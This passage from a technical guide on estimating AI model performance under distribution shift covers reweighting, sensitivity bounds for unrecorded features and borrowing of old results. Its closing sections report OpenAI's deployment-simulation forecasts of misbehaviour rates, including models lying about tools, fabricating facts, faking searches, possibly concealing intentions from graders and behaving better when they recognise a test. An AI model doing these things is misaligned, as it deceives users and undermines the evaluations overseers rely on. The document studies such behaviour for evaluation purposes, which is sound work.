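If the type I error rate is 7%, the company can keep raising the threshold for the final test above 1.96 standard errors and rerunning the simulation until the rate falls to 5%. It should then recheck the power, since a stricter test needs more prompts to reach the same power.

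## When the features that shifted were not recorded

Reweighting and blinded resizing both rely on recorded features. An unrecorded feature is one that affects success and has shifted, but is missing from the data used to compute the weights.

Suppose the long coding tasks in the three-category example are either clear requests or ambiguous ones, such as "make the report faster" without saying which report. The old model gets 80% of the clear requests right but only 40% of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous requests made up a quarter of the old long tasks, which gives the 70% success rate in the earlier table, but they make up half of the long tasks in deployment.

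| Category | Share of old set | Share of deployment | Success rate | Weight used | Correct weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short coding tasks | 60% | 30% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long coding tasks, clear | 22.5% | 20% | 80% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Long coding tasks, ambiguous | 7.5% | 20% | 40% | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Non-English tasks | 10% | 30% | 40% | 3 | 3 |

The model's true deployment score is 63%. But the company recorded only the three original categories, and their shares are the same as before, so the weights don't change. The reweighted score is still 67%, with the same standard error of 1.85 points.

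The resizing rule also gives the same answer, 464 new prompts to detect an 8-point difference, whether 25% or 50% of the long tasks in deployment are ambiguous, because the weights don't change. A larger sample can make up for precision lost to uneven weights, but it can't correct this bias. The old model's score is 4 points too high, so an equally good replacement will look 4 points worse. With 464 prompts, the test will report a difference about 29% of the time instead of 5%, and with an unlimited number of new prompts, that rises to 58%.

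If the company had recorded ambiguity, the rule would have added about 50 prompts, because the correct weights are more uneven. The main benefit, though, would have been a more accurate score of 63% instead of 67%.

### Features recorded in only one dataset

Suppose the testers labelled the ambiguous requests in the old test set, but nobody has labelled the deployment requests. The error from ignoring ambiguity is

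deployment share of long tasks × change in the ambiguous share × difference in success rates,

or 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 4 points. The company knows everything here except the ambiguous share in deployment, so it can try a range of values. Each 10-point rise in that share lowers the score by 1.6 points. If the company is confident that between 25% and 60% of long tasks are ambiguous, the score is between 61.4% and 67%. Even if it has no idea, the score must be between 55% (all ambiguous) and 71% (none).

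Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator*, developed this kind of analysis for clinical trials. They had results from a trial of a stop-smoking programme for patients in treatment for alcohol or drug use, and wanted to estimate the programme's effect on all such smokers in the US. The effect depended on how addicted people were to cigarettes, which was recorded in the trial but not in the national survey that described the target population.

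One of their methods calculates each weight by multiplying two factors. The first comes from the features in both datasets. The second is the share of people in the target population with the patient's value of the missing feature, divided by the same share in the trial, counting only people who match the patient on everything else. For an ambiguous long task, the weight is 1.33 × (50% / 25%) = 2.67. Only the 50% is unknown, so only it needs to be varied. Nguyen and colleagues advise checking that the trial covers the range under consideration. If deployment requests are vaguer than anything in the old test set, the old grades can't be used to estimate how well the model handles them.

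The company may be able to measure the ambiguous share instead of guessing it. Someone can judge whether a request is ambiguous without running the model or grading an answer, which usually takes much less work than a full evaluation. Labelling 200 randomly chosen long tasks from deployment would estimate the ambiguous share to within about 3.5 points, and the resulting error in the score would typically be about 0.6 points.

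The reverse case, where the feature was recorded in deployment but not in the old test set, is harder. The logs may show whether each user is a beginner, while the company's own testers wrote the old prompts without recording what kind of user they were imitating. The company then knows the share of beginners in deployment, but not their share in the old test set or how much being a beginner affects success. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *Causal effect on a target population*, work through the possible patterns of missing features for trials and find that some require assuming one quantity and others two. If the company kept the old prompts and the feature is visible in the text, labelling the prompts removes the problem.

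Predicting the missing feature can help only if the prediction uses something new about the deployment requests, such as their text. Colnet and colleagues prove that predicting it with a linear model gives no improvement when the treatment effect varies linearly with the features. In the example, 25% of long tasks in the old data are ambiguous, so a model given only a request's category will predict that 25% are ambiguous in deployment too, and the estimated score will again be 67%.

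### Features recorded with errors

A language model could read every request and label the ambiguous ones, but it will make mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of ambiguous requests and also flags 10% of clear ones, at the same rates in both datasets. It then flags 27.5% of the old long tasks and 45% of the new ones. The old model's success rate is 51% on the flagged tasks and 77% on the rest, so weighting by these labels gives a score of 65.2% and reduces the error from 4 points to 2.2.

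If a yes-or-no label has the same error rates in both datasets and its mistakes are unrelated to success, weighting by it removes a share of the bias equal to the squared correlation between the label and the true feature in the old data. Here the correlation is 0.68, so a label that looks fairly accurate removes only 46% of the bias.

The company can do better if it knows the labeller's error rates, which it can estimate by checking a sample of labels by hand. If 45% of the new tasks are flagged, the true ambiguous share is

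(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%.

A similar calculation on the old grades recovers the success rates of 80% and 40%, and the corrected score is 63%. Dividing by 0.70 magnifies chance errors, and a poor labeller would magnify them much more. If it caught only 30% of ambiguous requests, for example, the company would have to divide by 0.20.

The correction also works only if the error rates are the same in both datasets. Suppose the labeller flags 20% of clear requests as ambiguous in deployment, perhaps because users write less carefully than testers. It will flag half of the long tasks, and a company that assumes a 10% rate will estimate that 57% are ambiguous. The estimated score would be 61.9%, about a point too low. Checking labels by hand is therefore worthwhile in both datasets, not only the old one.

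### Features nobody recorded

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways a feature can be missing. It may be outside the text, such as who wrote a request or who graded the answer. Or it may be in the text but absent from the numerical summary used to compute the weights, so a person reading the request would notice it but the evaluator's statistical model has no access to it.

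If the feature is in the text, the company may be able to find it by training a classifier on the full text to distinguish long tasks in the old benchmark from long tasks in deployment. If the only change is that more requests are ambiguous, the best possible classifier will be right 62.5% of the time. Someone can then read the requests it most confidently classifies as deployment and look for what they have in common. The classifier may not be able to detect a feature outside the text.

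The missing feature might also be whatever determined which old answers were graded. Ulichney and Coston note that such a feature can make success rates appear to differ between two populations when they don't.

If the company can't identify the feature, it can still limit how much damage one could do. Lin and colleagues adapt a formula from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, a paper on the same problem in economics. It limits the size of the error to

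ρ × *C*<sub>Y</sub> × *C*<sub>D</sub> × σ × ν.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example | Known from the data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ | Residual spread: how far grades typically fall from the predicted success rate | 0.375 | Yes |
| ν | Square root of the average squared weight | 1.26 | Yes |
| *C*<sub>Y</sub> | How much the missing feature would improve the predictions | 0.25 | No |
| *C*<sub>D</sub> | How much the missing feature would change the weights | 0.34 | No |
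| ρ | Correlation between the errors in the predictions and the errors in the weights, ignoring its sign | 1 | No |

σ and ν come from the old grades and the recorded weights. σ² is the average of success rate × (1 − success rate) over the old set, or 0.141. If the recorded features predicted every grade perfectly, σ would be zero and no missing feature could cause an error. ν² is 1.583, which is also the number of old results divided by their effective sample size. Uneven weights therefore increase the possible bias as well as the random error.

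The company predicts 70% success on every long task, but the right figure is 40% or 80%, depending on whether the task is ambiguous. Knowing which tasks are ambiguous would explain 6.4% of the variance that σ² measures. The strength parameter *C*<sub>Y</sub> is the square root of that share, about 0.25. The same knowledge would raise the average squared weight from 1.583 to 1.761, an increase of 11.2%. The other strength parameter, *C*<sub>D</sub>, is the square root of that increase, about 0.34.

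A missing feature could have large values of both and still cause no error, if the inputs with the wrong weights are not the ones with the wrong predictions. The correlation ρ accounts for this. In the example, the company underweights exactly those tasks whose success rate it overestimates, so the correlation is perfect. Multiplying all five terms gives 0.04, the true 4-point error.

Lin and colleagues define ρ as the squared correlation but square it again in their bound, which seems to be a mistake. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the plain correlation, and with that definition the formula gives the exact error, not a limit on it. The two versions agree in the example because the correlation is perfect. If the correlation were 0.5, the true error would be 2 points, but the formula with the squared correlation would give only 1, so it would not be a bound. The evaluator should use the plain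 correlation, or set it to 1 to be safe.

Setting both ρ and *C*<sub>Y</sub> to 1 leaves only *C*<sub>D</sub> to guess, but the resulting limit is usually too loose to be very useful. In the example, it would be 16 points with the correct *C*<sub>D</sub>.

### A test on altered mathematics problems

Lin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The old test set was MATH, a collection of high school math competition problems. The new inputs came from MATH-Perturb, which alters MATH problems in two ways. The simple version changes surface details such as the numbers, while the hard version changes the reasoning a problem requires.

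A doubly robust method overestimated GPT-4.1's real performance on both versions of the altered problems. The overestimate was larger for the hard version.

The weights give a likely reason. Lin and colleagues computed them from six representations of the text: two that count words by category, three older embedding models and GPT-4.1's own. With four of the five weaker representations, the average squared weight for the hard version was close to 1, its value when nothing has shifted. The effective sample size would then be nearly the full number of old results, and a resizing rule based on the weights would add almost no prompts. An evaluator would conclude that the hard problems were much like the originals, although they required different reasoning. The fifth, a word-counting method called Empath, gave a large negative value, which is impossible for an average of squares, so the estimate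 had failed. Only GPT-4.1's representation showed a large shift.

This is good evidence that weights can miss a harmful shift in real text, but weaker evidence that the bound would have helped. Lin and colleagues found the strength of the missing features by increasing the product ρ*C*<sub>Y</sub>*C*<sub>D</sub> until the bound met the model's true performance, which they knew from graded answers to the altered problems. An evaluator without those grades would have had to choose the product in advance.

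Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH during training, but not MATH-Perturb. If so, the unrecorded feature is whether the model had already seen the problem, and the share of seen problems fell from 100% to zero. None of the old results come from problems GPT-4.1 hadn't seen, so overlap fails. *C*<sub>D</sub> then has no finite value, and no choice of strengths makes the bound valid.

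### Choosing plausible strengths

An evaluator can choose *C*<sub>Y</sub> and *C*<sub>D</sub> by pretending that one of the recorded features is missing, measuring how strong it would have been, and assuming that the unrecorded feature is no stronger. Lin and colleagues suggest this for large language models. When they had a richer representation of the text, they instead used it as a stand-in for the full text.

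Suppose the company pretends that it never recorded language, so non-English tasks are grouped with the long coding tasks. *C*<sub>Y</sub> is then 0.21 and *C*<sub>D</sub> is 0.39. With ρ set to 1, a missing feature as strong as language could change the score by up to 3.9 points, which gives a range of 63.1% to 70.9%. If the company instead pretends that it never distinguished short coding tasks from long ones, the score could change by up to 3.4 points. Both ranges are sensible, but they narrowly miss the true score of 63%.

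The method can fail much worse than this. Companies tend to record features that are easy to record, such as language and length, and these may not be the ones that matter most. Several missing features can also shift together. And if the recorded features miss a shift completely, as four of the text representations nearly did with the hard mathematics problems, dropping some of those features will probably make *C*<sub>D</sub> look small too. Chernozhukov and colleagues present benchmarking as a way to use a judgment that the missing feature is weaker than certain recorded ones, but that judgment has to come from outside the data.

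The right strength can also vary widely between datasets. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models to do well under the worst case that the bound allows, and tried different values of ρ*C*<sub>Y</sub>*C*<sub>D</sub>. Performance on new data peaked at about 0.06 for detecting hate speech and about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences. In the three-category example, where the true value is 0.085, a value of 0.06 would allow an error of 3 points and 0.8 would allow 38. The value for emotional tone was high because Lin and colleagues had split the sentences by the tone the writer intended, which the text only partly reveals, but an evaluator can't count on knowing about such a split.

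Chernozhukov and colleagues also work backwards from the decision. Their robustness value is the smallest strength at which a missing feature could overturn a conclusion. Suppose the company will keep its model only if it succeeds on at least 60% of deployment requests. To bring the score down from 67% to 60%, a missing feature would have to account for about 14% of both the remaining variation in the grades and the average squared correct weight. Allowing for random error with a one-sided 95% limit lowers both thresholds to roughly 8%. Ambiguity accounts for 6% of one of these quantities and 10% of the other, so it is about strong enough to cast doubt on the decision.

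They applied this to 401(k) plans, which are workplace pension accounts in the US. Workers eligible for one had about $9,000 more in financial assets, after adjusting for income, age and other recorded features. The robustness value was 5.4%. The researchers then settled on differences between employers as the missing feature to consider, because some employers add money to their workers' accounts. From the usual size of those contributions, they estimated that these differences could explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets, and they allowed for 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. The bias could then be as much as $4,200, which would still leave the effect above zero.

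If the evaluator has a specific suspicion, this seems a better way to choose strengths than dropping recorded features. For example, a company that has just added a voice interface could ask how many requests now come from speech and how much worse the model might plausibly be at answering them.

### Limiting how wrong each weight can be

Another method, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how far each correct weight can be from the recorded one. The evaluator might assume that every correct weight is between half and twice the recorded weight. This would be true in the example, where the correct weight is twice the recorded weight for ambiguous tasks and two-thirds of the recorded weight for clear tasks.

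The worst case under this assumption is a missing feature that perfectly predicts which answers are wrong. For long tasks, where the old model failed 30% of the time, doubling the weight of every failure would lower the success rate from 70% to 40%. Doing the same for short tasks would lower it from 90% to 80%. For non-English tasks, halving the weight of every success would give the lowest possible rate, 20%. The overall score could then be as low as 46% and, by the same reasoning, as high as 84%.

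That is far wider than the range from benchmarking, mainly because the method assumes nothing about how strongly the missing feature affects success. The method is also very sensitive to rare inputs. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.1% of every category in the old set and 1% in deployment. Its correct weight is ten times the recorded one, so the evaluator has to allow for every weight being wrong by a factor of ten. The range then becomes 7% to 97%, even though the change in how common these requests are can't move the score by more than 0.9 points.

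Chernozhukov and colleagues object that the model assumes much more than necessary by limiting how wrong any single weight can be, because the error depends on how wrong the weights are on average. They suggest using the limit only as a guide to *C*<sub>D</sub>. If no weight is wrong by more than a factor Λ, then *C*<sub>D</sub>² is at most (Λ − 1)²/Λ. For a factor of 2 this is 0.5, so *C*<sub>D</sub> is at most 0.71. With the *C*<sub>Y</sub> of 0.21 from the language benchmark, a *C*<sub>D</sub> of 0.71 would limit the error to about 7 points.

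### Whether recorded shifts predict unrecorded ones

All of these bounds need an assumption about something nobody measured. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, looked for evidence that could replace that assumption. They used two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one site from the results at the other and the participants' age, sex, education, income and political views at both, then compared the prediction with the real result.

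Reweighting alone produced 95% prediction intervals that contained the real result well under 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment. Jin and colleagues explain that reweighting understated the remaining uncertainty. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in recorded features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

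Jin and colleagues found that the recorded shift usually set an upper limit on the unrecorded one when both were put on a common scale. They measured the recorded shift as the typical change in a feature's average, in standard deviations, and the unrecorded shift as the error left after reweighting, divided by the residual spread in outcomes. The unrecorded shift also tended to be larger where the recorded shift was larger. These patterns were not apparent without the rescaling.

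This suggests extending the interval around the reweighted score on each side by the recorded shift times the residual spread. In the replication studies, such intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much shorter than those from a worst-case method.

In the three-category example, however, the recorded shift is 0.54 standard deviations and the residual spread is 0.375, so the rule gives an interval that extends 20 points on either side of 67%. This interval contains the true score but is too wide for most decisions. The unrecorded shift is only a fifth of the recorded one. A company with graded results from several past periods could estimate this ratio from its own history, much as Jin and colleagues did with earlier experiments at the same sites, and might get a far shorter interval.

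The pattern may not hold for AI deployments. Jin and colleagues explain it with a model in which many small, random influences disturb recorded and unrecorded features alike. This is plausible for laboratories trying to follow the same instructions. But a company's traffic often changes for one large reason, such as a new customer or a new button in the app, and that could shift an unrecorded feature much more than the recorded ones. The pattern did hold in a third dataset, where researchers deliberately chose groups of participants who differed. But they probably chose the groups for differences in features they could observe, which would make the recorded shift larger than the unrecorded one.

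Evaluators often build a test set to match deployment on language, length and task type. The recorded shift is then close to zero by design, so the rule would give an interval with almost no allowance for unrecorded features. Jin and colleagues warn that in such cases the recorded features can't show how large the unrecorded shift is. The evaluator would have to assume a worst case or grade some new answers.

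## Grading fresh deployment samples to check, combine with or replace old results

An evaluator can avoid the problem of unrecorded features by grading a random sample of deployment inputs. If every request in the period has the same chance of selection, the sample will contain ambiguous requests, beginners' questions and everything else in roughly the same proportions as deployment, even if nobody recorded those features. The average grade is then an unbiased estimate of the deployment score, without weights or assumptions about exchangeability and overlap.

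The sample has to be random, so using one Monday morning's traffic won't work. The estimate describes only the period the sample came from, and the grader's mistakes still affect it.

### How many fresh grades the old results are worth

In the ambiguous-request example, the true deployment score is 63%. The reweighted score averages 67%, with a standard error of 1.85 points, so its typical error is √(4² + 1.85²), or 4.4 points. A random sample of *n* deployment grades has a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37 / *n*), which is 4.4 points when *n* is 120. The company could therefore get the same typical error from about 120 fresh grades as from 1,000 reweighted results.

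If the share of ambiguous requests hadn't changed, the old results would have given an estimate as accurate as one from about 650 fresh grades. With the unrecorded shift, even an unlimited number of old results would only match about 145 fresh grades, because the 4-point bias would remain.

The company can reduce the number of grades needed from 120 to about 100 by fixing the shares of the three recorded categories in the fresh sample. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the company chooses requests at random within each category.

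The score from 120 fresh grades and the reweighted score have the same typical error, but the reweighted score's 95% confidence interval is too narrow. It extends 3.6 points on either side and contains the true score only 42% of the time. The interval from the fresh grades extends 8.6 points on either side and contains the true score about 95% of the time.

### Checking the old results

Comparing the reweighted score with the fresh score is a poor way to check whether the old results are still usable. To detect a 4-point bias with 80% power, the difference between the scores needs a standard error of at most 4 / 2.80, or 1.43 points. The reweighted score alone has a standard error of 1.85 points, so no number of fresh grades is enough.

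| Fresh grades | Power to detect the 4-point bias |
| --- | --- |
| 120 | 13% |
| 500 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| Unlimited | 58% |

If the difference is not statistically significant, the company has learned very little, so it should report an interval for the gap instead. With 500 fresh grades, that interval would extend 5.6 points on either side, showing that a 4-point bias is still possible.

Comparing success rates within categories is more sensitive, because all of the bias in this example comes from long coding tasks, where the success rate fell from 70% to 60%. If the company knew beforehand to test only long tasks, it would need about 420 fresh ones to detect this drop with 80% power. If it tests all three categories and corrects for the three chances of a false alarm, it needs about 940 fresh long tasks.

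A random sample would need about 1,050 requests to include 420 long tasks. Grading them all would estimate the deployment score with a standard error of 1.5 points, without using the old results. So in this example, proving the old results wrong takes more grading than replacing them.

### Pooling, discounting and shrinking

The company could also combine the two scores. The best weight for the old score is

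*F* / (*F* + *O* + *b*²),

where *F* and *O* are the variances of the fresh and old scores and *b* is the bias of the old one. With 120 fresh grades, this comes to one half. The average of the two scores would have a typical error of 3.1 points, as good as 240 fresh grades. Unfortunately, the company doesn't know *b*. The methods below handle this in different ways.

*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the **test-then-pool** procedure for trials. The statistician tests whether the old and new controls differ, then pools all the controls with equal weight if the difference isn't significant and discards the old ones if it is.

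With a **power prior**, the statistician raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, so at a power of 0.5 each old result counts as half a result. In the example, the ideal power is about 0.18. The power can be fixed in advance or estimated from the data, in which case it falls as the old and new results diverge.

*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) studies **robust mixture priors**, which start with a probability, such as 50%, that the old data apply to the new patients. The remaining probability goes to a vague prior that makes little use of the old data. The new outcomes then update these probabilities. If the vague prior is too vague, it predicts the new data so poorly that the old data keep most of their weight even when they conflict with the new.

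Methods that borrow less from old results the more the datasets differ are called dynamic borrowing. In a simple version, the company estimates the denominator in the formula for the best weight, *F* + *O* + *b*², from the squared gap between the two scores, which has that average. It uses the squared gap when that is larger than *F* + *O*, and *F* + *O* otherwise. Suppose 120 fresh grades give a score of 60%, against 67% from the old results. *F* is 20 squared points, *O* is 3.4, and the squared gap is 49. The old score gets a weight of 20 / 49, or 41%, and the combined score is 62.9%. If the two scores had been nearly equal, the old one would have had a weight of 85%.

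The table compares the typical errors of these approaches, in percentage points. "Always pool" weights each score by its precision and ignores any bias. The test in "test then pool" uses a 5% significance level.

| Method | 120 fresh grades, no bias | 120 fresh grades, 4-point bias | 500 fresh grades, no bias | 500 fresh grades, 4-point bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old results only | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
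| Fresh grades only | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Always pool | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Test then pool | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Shrinking weight | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Test then pool does poorly when there is a bias. With 120 fresh grades, the test misses the bias 87% of the time. When it finds a difference, the fresh score is usually too low by chance, so the company throws out the old results just when they would have helped most. The shrinking weight avoids this sudden switch and loses little accuracy when there is no bias.

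No method is best in every column, and one with a smaller typical error can still have a confidence interval that misses the true score too often. If the company always pools 120 fresh grades with the biased old score, its 95% interval contains the true score only about half the time.

### Why borrowing can't give free power

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that for many standard tests, dynamic borrowing cannot both increase power when the old data are good and protect against bad old data under strict control of the type I error rate.

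Once a trial starts, the old data are fixed, so any rule for borrowing from them only determines which new outcomes would count as success. In many common settings, one test has the highest possible power for its error rate at every effect size. A borrowing rule with the same error rate cannot have more power than that test.

Their example is a trial in 40 children, where a response rate of 20% would be uninteresting. In an earlier trial of the same drug, 12 of 40 adults responded. The power column below comes from a binomial calculation that assumes children respond as often as the adults did.

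| Method | Responders needed | Type I error rate | Power if 30% respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior fixed at 0.5, or robust mixture prior | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Data-driven power prior, or test then pool | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing raises power here only because it lowers the number of responders required. Researchers with no adult data could get the same error rates and power by requiring 12 or 11 responders instead of 13. If researchers who borrow tighten the rules until the error rate is back under 5%, every method in the table requires 13 again. Likewise, if a company will deploy a model only when a fresh sample shows it is right more than 60% of the time, borrowing old results can raise the test's power only by lowering the number of correct answers required.

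*Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) reports simulations with a controlled error rate and more power than earlier borrowing methods such as test then pool. Such results don't necessarily contradict the point above, because a method can beat earlier borrowing methods without beating the best test that ignores old data. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend comparing every borrowing method with a test that borrows nothing and has the same, possibly inflated, error rate.

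The theorem still allows some borrowing between groups when several are studied at once. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) considers trials of one drug in several patient groups, where no single statistical test is best for every pattern of effects. An evaluator grading fresh requests in ten languages is in a similar position, and could reasonably use the Spanish grades to help estimate performance in Portuguese.

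### Control over a plausible range

Strict control of the error rate protects against any difference between old and new data, even an implausible one. If the evaluator can say in advance how large the difference could be, controlling the error rate for differences up to that size may be enough.

Weru and colleagues calculated how much this could help in a trial with 20 treated patients, 20 new controls and 15 old ones. Without borrowing, the type I error rate is 2.5% and power is 75%. The last column compares borrowing with a test that ignores the old controls but has the same worst-case error rate.

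| Largest difference allowed (standard deviations) | Worst type I error rate | Largest gain in power (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.8 |

In the first row, borrowing adds almost 10 points of power without raising the error rate. But the gain nearly disappears by the time the difference reaches 0.5 standard deviations, and Weru and colleagues warn that restricting the range can make borrowing look better than it is. With this version of the method, the error rate approaches 100% if the difference is large enough.

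Evaluators can usually tolerate less bias than these figures suggest, because they have far more old data. With only 15 old controls, a bias of 0.5 standard deviations is about twice the standard error of the old average. The company's reweighted score is much more precise, so a bias of 4 points is more than twice its standard error. To benefit from borrowing, the company would need good reason to think the bias is well under 4 points, and the bounds on unrecorded features rarely give one.

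Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would still let researchers borrow old data, but would give up strict control of the type I error rate and ask whether the old data can be trusted. The sepsis paper *Bayesian methods* explicitly takes this approach for a trial called TIGRIS. The planned analysis uses results from an earlier trial and allows a higher type I error rate, because a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) make the allowed increase in error depend on the observed conflict between old and new data.

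According to *FDA's Bayesian Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Cytel, the FDA's draft guidance accepts that calibrating to a type I error rate "may not be applicable or appropriate" when a trial borrows outside data. An evaluator who uses this approach should publish the assumed range and the worst error rate within it.

### Using old results only to make predictions

Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to combine cheap information with fresh grades. The estimate is

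average prediction over all deployment inputs + average of (grade − prediction) over the fresh graded sample.

Suppose an automated judge marks 72% of 10,000 logged answers as right. An expert grades a random 120 of them and finds 66% right, while the judge marked 75% of the same 120 as right. The judge's figure is 9 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 72 − 9, or 63%.

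This is nearly the doubly robust formula, except that the grades in the correction come from deployment instead of the old test set. Those grades need no weights, and a bad judge or an unrecorded shift makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The poor coverage in the tests by Guerdan and colleagues came from human ratings that weren't a random sample.

If the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the grades, the log is large and the predictions are scaled optimally, then 120 grades combined with the predictions give an estimate about as precise as 235 grades alone.

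The old results can supply the predictions. In the ambiguous-request example, the company would predict 90%, 70% and 40% for the three categories. These average 67% over the logs, and the fresh sample would lower the estimate by 4 points on average. The 120 fresh grades would then give about as precise an estimate as 140 grades would alone. This gain is modest, roughly what the company could get by fixing the category shares. Old results with richer features might predict better, and using them this way can't bias the estimate. The gain is consistent with the theorem on borrowing because the extra information comes from ungraded deployment inputs.

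### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

A random sample of deployment answers doesn't exist for a model that nobody has released. OpenAI's researchers get close to one by replaying earlier conversations through the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message.
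2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have an automated grader label the replies for each kind. The share with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

The study covered four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half of these conversations, about 700,000, came from GPT-5.4 and served to check forecasts rather than make them.

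The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. They therefore made these later forecasts, which are the main ones, without having seen the outcomes, but after OpenAI had decided to release the model. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

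### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The individual GPT-5.4 rates in the paper also give a median error of about 1.5 times, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gives about the same median error.

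The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and nobody could have made it from the old rate. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would be more accurate than the old rates overall, but the results did not support this (*p* = 0.66). Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours.

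They point out that simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most wants to know about. However, this selection favours simulation, because the old rate is off by at least that factor for every behaviour in the group. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will be in that group. Simulation was closer for only three of the other nine behaviours.

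Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI's standard tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These are the widely quoted figures of 92% and 54%. The 13 cases cover disallowed content across three releases, and again include only those where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. Only four come from GPT-5.4.

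Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, since no model produced extremist content on those tests. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method got 7 of 9 right. Simulation probably predicts the direction of change better, but the evidence for a gap as wide as 92% to 54% is weak.

### Where the remaining error comes from

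Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to separate simulation error from error caused by changed traffic. This replay uses the same model and traffic as the real deployment, so any difference in rates must come from the simulation or from chance. Comparing it with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of changed traffic.

**Changed traffic** contributed less to the largest errors than imperfect simulation did. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Reweighting the old conversations to match the new mix could have reduced only the part of the error due to changed traffic. Rates also varied within a single deployment, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent traffic. They caution that changes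 to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. A major new product feature could shift traffic much more than these releases did.

**Excluded users** are harder to assess. Both the replays and the check after release left out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, along with temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. If the model misbehaves more with attached files, the forecast and the check could agree perfectly and both be wrong about ChatGPT as a whole.

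**Grader error** can go unnoticed in the same way. One automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the replays and the real traffic. If it missed half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast would still look accurate. Some labels also depend on the model's written reasoning, so they would stop working if future models concealed their intentions.

**Simulated tools** matter most for agents, which may make hundreds of calls to files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then had a model judge which session in a pair was real. When the imitator had only basic information, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the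 time. When the imitator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, read-only network access and records of past tool calls, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. However, GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge, so a different judge might still notice differences that it missed.

Counts of rare behaviours also vary by chance. A behaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies would appear about 10 times in a sample of 200,000, but that count would typically be off by about a third. OpenAI puts the method's limit at roughly 1 in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace targeted tests for rare catastrophes.

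Replay does remove one error that reweighting can't. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, results from inputs that look like tests will overstate how well it behaves in deployment. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with 5.1% of replays and at least 98.9% of conversations from the standard evaluations. Reweighting can't correct the error because almost none of the old results come from inputs that look like ordinary use.

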